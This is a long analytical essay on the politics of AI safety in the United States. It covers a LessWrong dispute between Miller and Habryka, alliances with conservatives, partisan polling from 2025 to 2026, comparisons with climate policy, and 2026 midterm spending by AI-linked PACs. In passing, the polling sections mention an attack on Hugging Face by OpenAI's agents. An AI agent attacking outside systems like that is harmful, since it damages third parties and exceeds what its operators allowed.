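Losing even a few Democrats could decide a vote. Suppose 50 senators support a bill, 45 of them Democrats. A conservative campaign that wins 12 more Republicans and loses two Democrats reaches the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If it loses three, the bill fails, but without the campaign it would have fallen ten votes short. The possibility of a backlash is therefore a reason to avoid insulting Democrats, but only a weak reason not to engage Republicans.

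### What did Habryka and Miller disagree about?

Oliver Habryka complained in 2024 that the field's largest donor discouraged work with the right. In September 2025, he became one of Miller's main critics on LessWrong. They argued about Miller's manners and about whom the public should blame for dangerous AI.

The first began when a participant in the thread about the conference asked whether people in AI safety really needed such allies. Another answered that Miller was already a community member in good standing. Habryka disagreed. He liked some of Miller's work but thought Miller had broken too many norms of reasonable discussion, especially on Twitter. He quoted posts by Miller, including one in which Miller called someone a "sociopathic ghoul".

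Miller replied that Twitter, now called X, was for influence and persuasion, and that he wrote differently there than on LessWrong or in academic work. Habryka accepted that the standards differed but considered Miller too aggressive even for Twitter. By then, the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had been assassinated. Miller wrote that this was what aggression looked like, and that calling speech aggressive was usually an excuse for censorship. Habryka answered that he had written his comment before he heard the news, and that "aggressive" can also describe words in everyday English.

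Habryka had also accused Miller of calling for violence. When Miller denied it, Habryka searched Miller's posts, found no clear example, and apologized in case he was wrong. Another participant also searched and mostly found Miller speaking against violence. Habryka offered to use a word other than "aggression". Miller conceded nothing about his tone. A third participant thought that Habryka himself was often insulting online and that the community judged outsiders more harshly than insiders for the same behavior.

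Miller and Habryka's second argument, in the comments on *My talk on AI risks*, was more useful. Miller had written that laws and treaties would come too slowly, so the public should morally stigmatize "anyone associated with" building superintelligence. Habryka thought people should first understand the risks accurately, including which ones are real. Miller asked what people were supposed to do once they understood them. He argued that waiting for the next election would not stop the companies in time, but that shame could work quickly by taking away the prestige of the job.

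Habryka then conceded that he favored strong social consequences for people responsible for building superintelligence, and accepted that the public would sometimes blame the wrong person. But he wanted to spare people who were merely "associated" with it, such as engineers who work on self-driving cars or people trying to stop dangerous AI. Miller called this very reasonable and largely agreed. He did not object to narrow systems such as self-driving cars or matchmaking apps.

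The agreement left out safety researchers at AI companies, the people the field argues about most. Miller thinks much of their work is public relations that makes the companies look responsible. He had also listed "Rationalists", the community around LessWrong, among the groups that treat AI as a god. He later explained that he meant the groups overlap, that he was in many ways a Rationalist himself, and that many Rationalists had been central to the study of AI risk. But his audience in Washington heard only the list, and a Senate aide who took it seriously might discount advice from the researchers who know the most about the danger.

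A campaign of stigma could also hurt outreach to Republicans. The Public First network, which supports candidates of both parties, has taken large gifts from Anthropic. If the campaign succeeded, a Republican who took that network's help would have to explain accepting support funded by a company that Miller wants conservatives to treat as traitors.

Habryka and Miller disagreed about how to talk to conservatives, not whether to. Habryka wanted someone more careful to do it, and Miller thought that people who had never attended such a conference weren't qualified to judge what worked there. Advocates could test Miller's view by giving a conservative audience the same speech without the insults.

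### Do alliances strengthen people with harmful aims?

A LessWrong user called dr_s raised a moral objection in the thread about the conference. He believed the administration was breaking the law with the help of people who looked away. He therefore saw refusing to work with its supporters as a way to avoid complicity, and he thought it unfair to dismiss that refusal as a display of virtue.

Another participant compared the proposed alliance to America's alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, arguing that when someone sincerely offers to help save the world, you should accept even if you find them distasteful. The comparison also gives a reason for caution, because the wartime alliance helped defeat Germany but left Stalin in control of much of Eastern Europe. Even someone who thinks the alliance was right can consider that a terrible outcome.

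How much an alliance strengthens someone depends on how much influence they already had. Josh Hawley is already a senator, so he gains almost no standing when a safety group endorses his testing bill. But the Center for AI Safety helped create Humans First, which Amy Kremer now chairs. If she used the Humans First mailing list for another campaign to deny an election result, the center would have contributed to that too. Someone who finds this unacceptable can refuse to create organizations for people like Kremer and still lobby for Hawley's bill.

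People who consider any cooperation with Trump's supporters wrong will object whichever partner is chosen. Their objection is a matter of conscience, and how much weight it deserves depends partly on how likely and how near they think an AI catastrophe is. dr_s himself said the alliance would be easier to accept for someone desperate enough about extinction.

### Would conservative allies stay?

He also objected on practical grounds that many complaints at the conference amounted to "the AI is bad because it does not agree with me politically". A company could satisfy those critics by releasing a chatbot with conservative opinions, without making anyone safer. He would have trusted the Catholic Church more than the movement, where he thought loyalty to Trump mattered more than any policy. He expected many of the allies to disappear if Trump embraced AI.

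When Miller asked dr_s how many Trump supporters he had discussed AI safety with, dr_s said he was relying on the quotations in the article and the movement's behavior on other issues, which is thin evidence. However, his question about the conservative chatbot is a good way to sort possible allies. In the case of Miller's own talk, a conservative chatbot would probably remove most of his complaint about tutors with San Francisco values. It would do nothing about extinction or unemployment, and might make artificial girlfriends more popular with conservatives.

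Events since then count partly against the prediction about loyalty. Republican governors have opposed the White House on state AI laws, and Hawley has opposed it on liability. But Hawley found no Republican co-sponsor for his testing bill, and Doug Fiefia's bill failed in Utah. Some conservatives will defy Trump on AI, but so far not enough have done so to pass a law he opposes.

Advocates can limit the damage by asking allies for things that are hard to take back. A senator's vote for a law still counts if he changes his mind a year later, but his signature on a declaration loses most of its value.

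### The case for choosing a party

Some advocates think it is a mistake to court both parties. Politicians have little reason to take offense at an issue that neither party owns, but they can also easily ignore it. A party that adopts an issue supplies donors, activists and legislative staff, and keeps working on it when it is out of power. These advocates usually want that party to be the Democrats, because regulating AI companies requires the government to act against a rich industry. Hawley's testing bill supports their argument, since it has stalled despite having a sponsor from each party.

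Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of people, without any Republican votes. When Republicans controlled the government in 2017, they tried to repeal it and lost in the Senate by 51 to 49, because three Republican senators voted no. Congress has weakened parts of the law since, but its basic structure has survived.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 fared less well. It created or extended large tax credits for clean energy and passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. Three years later, Republicans ended many of the credits early, even though much of the investment they attracted had gone to Republican districts. The tax law that ended them also passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. But the part of the 2022 law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices stayed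 in force.

One explanation is that repealing the health law would have taken insurance from people who already had it, while ending the energy credits mostly affected future purchases and projects. An AI safety law would have trouble winning defenders like the people who had insurance. If it worked, nobody could point to the catastrophe it had prevented, while the companies that paid for the tests would know exactly how much they had spent.

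Senate rules, however, would probably make a testing requirement for AI models harder to repeal than the energy credits. Both parties dealt with the credits through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but is limited to measures that affect spending or revenue. A testing requirement would probably not qualify, so it would need 60 votes to pass and 60 to repeal. A party that passed such a law could expect it to remain law, although a hostile president could still appoint people who didn't enforce it.

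The filibuster and Trump's veto would make federal legislation hard to pass. In the new Congress, Democrats could hold hearings, bargain over spending bills, or wait for a larger majority. States where one party governs could pass laws faster, but a federal preemption law could undo them.

The choice therefore depends a good deal on when safety rules are needed. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years can't wait for a Democratic president. Someone who expects the worst danger between 2029 and 2033 might accept a law that lasts only one presidency. Advocates who want rules that still work in 2045 have the most reason to seek support from both parties.

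### The case for recruiting the left

Many people in the AI safety community are on the left, but they have little in common with left-wing groups such as warehouse workers' unions or campaigns to break up Google. Critics inside the community think it was a mistake to grow among libertarian-leaning engineers, some of whom went on to build or invest in AI companies, and that a protest movement would have done better.

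Unions have dues, members in every state and the power to strike. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood's writers won contract limits on how studios may use AI. People who work on bias and other present harms already favor stricter rules for AI companies, and some also support technical safety research. They might agree with safety advocates on more policies than nationalists do, particularly on international agreements, since a nationalist who wants to leave the United Nations is unlikely to support a global agency that inspects data centers.

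But these groups often want different things from AI policy than safety advocates do. The writers' contract restricts what studios do with AI but does nothing to stop a company from training a more dangerous model. Many artists oppose image generators, which some safety advocates regard as harmless narrow tools. Some on the left also think AI is mostly hype, and people who believe chatbots only plagiarize will not worry about losing control of them. Left-wing partners may also expect a safety group to take positions on many other subjects, which would make it harder for the group to work with Republicans later.

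Advocates may not have to choose between unions and the right. At the National Conservatism conference, Toscano urged conservatives to learn from unions' long experience with new technology, and said Trump could become one of the greatest presidents if he brought conservatives and unions together. A campaign about jobs could draw support from both. Advocates would find it harder to win both over to a treaty with China, which nationalists may resist, or to more federal money for safety research, which doesn't obviously help union members.

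### Separate campaigns, each sincere

A middle position is that progressives and conservatives should each make their own arguments for AI safety, and neither should manage the other. No one has to pretend to hold views they don't, and a union organizer doesn't have to share a stage with Kremer. The two halves of Humans First ended up with roughly this arrangement when they split.

It works only if the groups don't attack each other. Miller could have kept nearly all of his speech, including the parts on marriage and religion, but he would have had to drop the claim that AI is the work of conservatives' political enemies. A progressive group would likewise have to criticize AI billionaires without calling AI a Republican plot.

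The arrangement would also be demanding for funders. A donor would have to pay for speech he dislikes, and keep paying when a newspaper asks him about it. He would need to say in advance what would end a grant, such as a call for violence or a false claim about AI. He could not ask the two groups to clear their messages with each other or share a script. He would also have to disclose both grants from the start. Otherwise critics would probably trace the money, as they did with Humans First, and the campaigns would look like a single dishonest effort even though both were sincere.

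Equal budgets are unnecessary, and might be wasteful if one side has fewer good projects. But the smaller group needs enough money, for long enough, to survive without having to please the donor's friends. A donor unwilling to fund the other side directly could leave those grants to someone else, as Good Ventures once did with some right-of-center work, as long as another donor is willing to pay.

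Working separately suits public campaigns better than lawmaking. If a conservative group persuades ten Republican senators to support testing on condition that states keep their own laws, and a progressive group persuades 50 Democrats to support it on condition that developers pay for lost jobs, both groups have succeeded but no bill has 60 votes. Someone both groups trust then has to find out what each side would give up.

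## Is frontier AI safety becoming a partisan issue?

Frontier AI safety is not yet a partisan issue in the United States, but the parties are moving apart. Most voters in both parties want stricter rules for AI, and the main bills in Congress have sponsors from both. Since 2023, however, Democrats have grown more worried about AI and Republicans less so, and President Trump has told his supporters that talk of an AI takeover is a hoax.

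An issue becomes politicized when a position on it turns into a mark of party membership. This can happen at different speeds among voters, legislators and party leaders. If 60 percent of Republican voters favored a testing law that every Republican senator opposed, the law would look bipartisan in polls but partisan in Senate votes.

### How far apart are the voters?

Polls on AI measure at least three things: general worry about the technology, support for regulation, and belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. People who hold one of these views don't always hold the others. A parent might want strict rules for chatbots without believing that AI could kill everyone, and an engineer might think AI could kill everyone but not trust any government to prevent it.

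Pew Research Center has the longest record on general worry about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. Republican concern had fallen and Democratic concern had risen since two years earlier, when the figures were 59 percent and 46 percent.

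Pew repeated the question in June 2026 with 3,488 adults, and 52 percent were more concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks this result down by age, not party. Concern among adults under 30 had risen from 39 percent to 55 percent in two years. Young adults lean Democratic, so they may account for some of the change among Democrats.

Several newer polls give party figures for other questions. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults in October 2026, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. There was also a poll that month by the Associated Press and the research center NORC (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)) and one of registered voters by Reuters and Ipsos (Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress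 don't take AI risks seriously*). In June, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about a formal government review of new models, according to the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper.

| Opinion | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 2026 | 47% | 63% | 16 |
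| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 2026 | About half | About three-quarters | About 25 |
| The government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 2026 | 54% | 80% | 26 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, 2026 | 61% | 80% | 19 |
| The government should formally review new models | AI Policy Institute, 2026 | 64% | 76% | 12 |
| There is a high risk that AI will cause human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, 2026 | 24% | 40% | 16 |

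Democrats were more worried than Republicans on every question from 2026. Because the questions differ, the table can't show how much the gap has grown since 2025, but the direction fits Pew's earlier trend.

More than half of Republicans still wanted stricter regulation, however pollsters asked. The University of Georgia found similar results in Georgia, a swing state, when it interviewed 1,000 likely voters for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). Sixty-one percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving it to the companies.

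The gap was widest when pollsters asked whether the government was doing enough. Answers to this question partly reflect views of Trump, since a Democrat who says no is also criticizing his administration, and a Republican may say yes out of loyalty. The gap was narrowest for a specific policy, a formal review of new models. The poll may overstate support for this policy, because a group that supports regulation commissioned it. Trump had also signed an order eight days earlier asking developers to submit models for review voluntarily, so some Republicans may have thought of reviews as his idea.

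### Whose government would do the regulating?

Trust in the government to regulate AI also depends on who is president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that it would do so effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults. The share among all adults rose by only five points because the partisan shifts partly offset each other.

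This reversal probably has little to do with AI. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, and the pattern would probably reverse again under a Democratic president. Safety advocates should still take it into account, because a Democrat may want strict rules for frontier AI without wanting Trump's appointees to enforce them. In a Pew survey from March 2025, 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36 percent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

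The partisan shift in opinions of AI companies is harder to dismiss. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, that share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats. No election had changed who ran these companies, but many of their leaders had moved closer to Trump, and some voters may have adjusted their opinions of the industry to match.

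### Who believes in a catastrophe?

Estimates of how many Americans fear an AI catastrophe vary widely with the wording of the question. Twenty-seven percent of voters told the magazine The Argument that AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the ABC poll, 33 percent of adults saw a high risk of extinction. Reuters and Ipsos found that 62 percent of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

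These results are compatible because people can consider an event possible and worrying without expecting it. Advocates who say that most Americans fear extinction from AI are right if they mean that most consider it possible, but only about a third see a high risk.

In the ABC poll, the party gap on extinction was 16 points, the same as on whether AI is bad for society. But far more people in both parties worried that AI would hack secure computer systems. Overall, 73 percent saw a high risk of this, including majorities of both parties. The poll took place about three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so respondents could think of a real example.

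Only 6 percent of the 3,008 registered voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. Another 25 percent thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. (The poll ended in early June, before the Hugging Face attack, and AI may have become more important to voters since.) People who haven't thought much about an issue are more likely to adopt their party's position once it takes one.

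### The split over China and other countries

Republicans and Democrats agree more about the goals of AI policy than about what they would give up to reach them. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say the same about economic growth and competition with countries such as China.

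A Quinnipiac poll found that 86 percent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent would not. Even without party figures, this rules out broad Republican opposition. If 30 percent of adults are Republicans and every opponent was a Republican, only 30 percent of Republicans would have opposed the standards.

People were much less united when safety meant losing ground to other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to put the American lead first. Politicians who want to turn Republicans against AI rules would therefore do better to argue that the rules help China than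 that AI is safe.

Democrats and Republicans already disagree about international agreements on AI. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. They agreed more on protecting the public interest, which 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans prioritized.

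Republicans seem less isolationist when pollsters mention allies. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit focused on technology and national security, asked how the United States should develop AI. Only 19 percent of Republicans wanted it to work independently, and more preferred working with a large or small group of allies. This question was about building AI, not regulating it, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that advocates of an international limit would win more Republican support by presenting it as an agreement among friendly countries to constrain China than as a global agreement.

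### Does either party own the issue?

Voters don't yet associate AI policy with one party, and two polls taken a month apart disagreed about which party they trusted more to handle AI. In September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A month later, an ABC poll had Democrats ahead by 26 percent to 19 percent, but 49 percent trusted neither party.

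The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", the highest share for any issue. The figure was 22 percent among both Democrats and Republicans. The center suggests this may be because AI is a new political issue without established party lines.

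In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither was. A party leader who took a clear position would face little resistance from supporters who expected a different party line.

### What do the votes show?

In the best-known congressional vote on AI, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The margin is weak evidence that the parties agreed, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the freeze in the Senate, voted to remove it. Once a proposal is certain to lose, its supporters have little reason to vote for it, so the earlier negotiations reveal more about their views than the final count.

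The vote was also about who should regulate AI, not whether frontier developers should have to test their models. As Leicht noted, most of the groups that fought the freeze would not trade state laws for federal safety rules. A senator could vote to protect a state's child safety law, its musicians or its right to govern itself without caring about severe AI risk.

Neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote on binding safety rules for frontier developers, so for now the best evidence from Congress is bill sponsorship, which usually crosses party lines. Republican Josh Hawley wrote his testing bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and Republican Jay Obernolte wrote his federal framework with Democrat Lori Trahan. These partnerships show that the parties haven't taken opposite sides, but they don't show how the rest of Congress would vote.

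The dispute over the Obernolte–Trahan draft didn't follow party lines either, since safety groups attacked a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had written. Leicht complains that the advertisements against Trahan ignored the draft's safety provisions and instead linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

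These advertisements worked politically partly because they avoided frontier risk. But politicians who see them may decide to avoid frontier AI safety, which would leave the issue to the most partisan members. Leicht fears that the 2028 presidential primaries will push both parties toward crude populism on AI. That would be a failure of AI policy but not a partisan split, since the two parties could agree on bad rules.

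California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both passed legislatures with large Democratic majorities, and Democratic governors signed them. Democrats in both states could have passed the laws without any Republican votes, so their passage doesn't show that frontier AI safety is a bipartisan issue or that Republicans opposed the laws.

States with Republican majorities are a better test of whether Republicans will pass AI rules, and in two of them, rules proposed by Republicans failed. In Utah, Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. In Florida, the legislature did not pass an AI "bill of rights" promoted by Governor Ron DeSantis, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026).

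The Utah case is the best example of how national leaders can change legislators' behavior before voters change their minds. Nothing suggests that Utah's Republicans turned against the bill, and they later nominated Fiefia over a sitting senator. But a state senator who defies the White House risks losing its support, and quietly letting a bill die is unlikely to anger voters, because few of them rank AI among their main concerns.

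### How would the issue become partisan?

Issues usually become partisan in three steps. First, leaders of the two parties take opposing positions. Then the media report the disagreement so often that people learn which party holds which position. Finally, each party's supporters adopt its position, often without studying the issue, and politicians who disagree with their party start to fear primary challenges.

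A 2003 experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen shows how strong the last step can be. He gave students a description of either a very generous or a very strict welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Without this information, liberal students preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. Students who knew their party's position mostly followed it, even if this meant that liberals supported harsh cuts and conservatives supported lavish benefits. The students thought the policy's content had persuaded them.

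The experiment made it easier for parties to influence opinion than it is in real politics. Each student got one clear signal about an invented policy and heard no opposing view from the same party. On AI, Republicans hear from Trump but also from Hawley, DeSantis and Steve Bannon, who want stricter rules.

The first step has only partly happened. Trump argues that limits on AI would let China get ahead, but he has also supported kill switches and signed a voluntary safety accord. No Democratic leader has comparable power to set the party's position. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have both called for federal action, so voters would struggle to identify a partisan position on AI.

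The administration's attacks on Anthropic were clearer signs of partisanship. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of using fear to capture regulators, and Sriram Krishnan described the AI safety lobby as an ally of the left. Remarks like these politicize an issue more than an ordinary argument about regulation does, because Republicans hear that the people who want rules belong to the other side. But Anthropic was among the companies that signed Trump's accord in September 2026, which weakened that message.

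It is unclear whether the attacks changed what Republicans think. In August 2025, before Sacks's accusation, and again in October 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked voters whether AI could get out of control and threaten humankind. The share who agreed was about the same. But the overall figure could hide a split, since a ten-point fall among Republicans and a ten-point rise among Democrats would roughly cancel out. The Republican majorities for stricter regulation in the 2026 polls are more reassuring, because they show that neither the attacks nor Trump's later talk of a hoax had turned most Republicans against AI rules.

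Many Republicans support both Trump and stricter AI rules. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation, but only a third thought the administration had failed to take the risks seriously enough, so at least 28 percent wanted stricter rules without faulting the administration on this point. These voters would probably be pleased if Trump demanded a tough testing law, but if he campaigned against one, they would have to choose between supporting him and supporting stricter rules.

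Trump's most loyal supporters are already closer to him on AI than other Republicans are. In the ABC poll, 80 percent of Republicans who identified with the MAGA movement approved of his handling of the issue, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans. But they may not have learned their views on AI from him, since MAGA Republicans presumably approve of his handling of most things.

Data centers offer a better test, because Trump strongly supports them. Fifty-three percent of MAGA Republicans supported building more of them in the United States, compared with 30 percent of all adults. Yet 58 percent of Republicans opposed a new data center in their own community. Republicans seem more willing to accept the president's view when the data center would be built somewhere else. Most people don't expect an AI testing law to affect their street or electricity bill, so party leaders can influence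 opinion on frontier AI safety more easily than opinion on a nearby data center.

### Will AI go the way of climate change?

Safety advocates often cite climate change as an example of the partisan split they want to avoid. The parties' early agreement on that issue disappeared. In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. In polls that year, about half of the supporters of each party said global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did.

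Congress also divided along party lines. In 2009, the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill limiting greenhouse gas emissions, with only eight Republicans in favor. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 got no Republican votes.

AI resembles climate change in three ways. Both have produced a nearly unanimous Senate vote that concealed deep disagreements. Opponents of AI rules now argue, as opponents of climate treaties did, that limits on American industry would help China and other countries that don't accept them. And in both cases, rich companies have had a reason to persuade one party that regulation threatens prosperity.

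Some differences from climate policy should also slow the partisan split. Limits on emissions raise fuel and electricity prices for nearly everyone, while the costs of testing frontier models fall mainly on a few companies. Oil companies had fairly similar interests, but AI companies disagree about regulation and fund opposing political campaigns. Many Republican politicians were friendly with oil and coal companies and their workers, whereas populist conservatives distrust the technology industry and worry that AI will take jobs instead of creating them.

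The most encouraging difference is that Republicans started out more worried about AI than Democrats, according to Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2023. A Republican leader who wanted stricter rules would therefore be returning to a recent attitude among Republican voters.

On the other hand, AI could become partisan faster than climate change did. The gap on climate change took about a decade to open, while in Pew's data Republicans lost a 13-point lead in concern about AI in only two years. A small gap at the end of 2026 is therefore not a good reason to expect a small one in 2028.

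### Can advocates prevent it?

Some effective altruists have proposed ways to keep AI safety from becoming politicized. They recommend describing the issue in terms of shared values and technical problems, and treating the AI ethics community as neither an ally nor an enemy. They also want politicians and the public to have more reliable facts about AI, and prominent people from both parties to make joint statements.

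The advice about AI ethics has some support in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, the survey of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of every kind of AI rule it covered, but the gaps were largest on subjects that concern the ethics camp. In the study's statistical models, being a Republican lowered support by 0.40 points for rules on AI in parole and sentencing, by 0.39 for audits of biased hiring systems, and by 0.31 for rules to make AI "safe, robust, and fair". Each gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small differences between the three could be. Keeping a distance from AI ethics might help a little with Republicans, but it wouldn't make them as enthusiastic about regulation as Democrats are.

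The case for discussing AI safety in technical language relies on the precedent of the ozone treaty. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, Ronald Reagan supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0. But chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. A frontier developer that can't release its most capable model has no obvious substitute to sell, so it has more reason to fight the rules. Technical language probably didn't win bipartisan support for the ozone treaty by itself, and it is unlikely to be enough to win it for AI safety.

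Better public information seems more promising. In the ABC poll, majorities in both parties worried about hacking by AI systems, the danger with a recent and well-documented example. Similarly, in the focus groups described earlier, hearing about the Hugging Face attack made catastrophic risks more plausible to skeptical conservatives. One suggestion is a confidential database in which AI companies would report accidents and near misses, as pilots do. Companies might report more honestly if nobody could publish their names. But Republicans and Democrats can't learn the same facts from secret reports, so someone would also have to publish regular summaries of the incidents.

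A more basic problem is that some of this advice suits an earlier stage of the debate. Political scientists distinguish issues that a few specialists handle out of public view from issues that the parties fight over in public. Expert forums and agreed standards work best for the first kind. AI safety was that kind of issue for years, but by the fall of 2026 the president was posting about it and candidates were running ads about AI. Specialists can still write the details of a law, but not without the parties noticing.

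The advice also barely addresses party leaders, who probably matter most. Advocates can't stop Trump from calling AI risk a hoax by wording a report more carefully, but they can help prominent Republicans who already support AI rules stay visible. Republican voters who hear only Trump get one clear signal, as Cohen's students did, but if they also hear a Republican governor defend a particular testing law, they have a way to support it without feeling like Democrats.

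Even if AI becomes partisan, some safety measures could keep support in both parties. Gun control has divided Republicans and Democrats for decades, yet most voters in both parties want to keep guns away from people under restraining orders for domestic violence. Tests for whether a model can help build biological weapons might similarly keep bipartisan support. An international limit on superintelligence probably would not, since the parties already disagree about whether to coordinate with other countries. Advocates who think only such a limit can prevent a catastrophe therefore have more to lose from politicization than those who would be satisfied with testing.

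## What happened when AI safety money backed both parties in 2026?

Public First, the main political network on the safety side, backed 17 congressional candidates in 2026. Ten won, and its Democrats did better than its Republicans. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress that year, and Republicans backed by the AI industry also lost competitive races, so the results don't show that backing Republicans was a mistake. Public First's largest spending, $15 million, also went to a Democrat who lost a New York primary.

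### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the AI industry's network, started in August 2025. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. The network supported Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

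The network copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The strategy is to raise so much money that politicians fear it, spend heavily against a few opponents of the industry, and reward allies in both parties.

Leading the Future announced it had $140 million, but by July its three super PACs had reported raising only $75.8 million. That total is consistent with their spending of at least $54 million and the just over $20 million they had left. The other $64 million or so may have been pledges that donors never paid, or money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

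Public First is the rival network on the safety side. Its nonprofit parent, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections.

That makes it hard to tell who paid for the election campaigns. By the end of September, the Democratic committee had raised $20.7 million, $15.4 million of it from the nonprofit Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $8.4 million for the Republican committee, $7.9 million of it from Public First Action. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, this $23 million came from other donors, whose names it doesn't have to publish. Dario Amodei personally gave another $1 million to the network's lead super PAC, according to Axios'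 *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The condition restricts the nonprofit less than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit plans to spend $10 million of its own on advertisements about AI policy. If a company then gives it $10 million for the same purpose, the nonprofit can run the advertisements with the company's money and send its own $10 million to a super PAC.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Federal filings show only $26.4 million in independent spending for or against candidates. The rest may include issue advertisements and transfers to other groups.

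About 70 percent of the $26.4 million went through the Democratic committee, but $15 million of that was for a single candidate, Alex Bores. In all other races, the Democratic committee spent $3.5 million and the Republican one $7.9 million. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting the Democrat Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Public First's known spending on races other than the Bores primary was therefore fairly even, at about $6.5 million on the Democratic side and $7.9 million on the Republican.

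A third group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. It attacks industry-backed candidates of both parties. Axios reported in April that Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on how well they supported President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose.

### Alex Bores and the primaries

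Public First and Leading the Future fought hardest over a seat that Democrats were almost certain to keep. Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, about 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries.

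Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had chosen to make an example of, but it gained little on policy because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. It may have hoped mainly to scare other politicians. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, said the network had tried to "intimidate" lawmakers into staying away from AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill now has to weigh the $8 million spent on hostile advertisements against the $15 million the other side spent in reply.

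After the victory in the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and in September he withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

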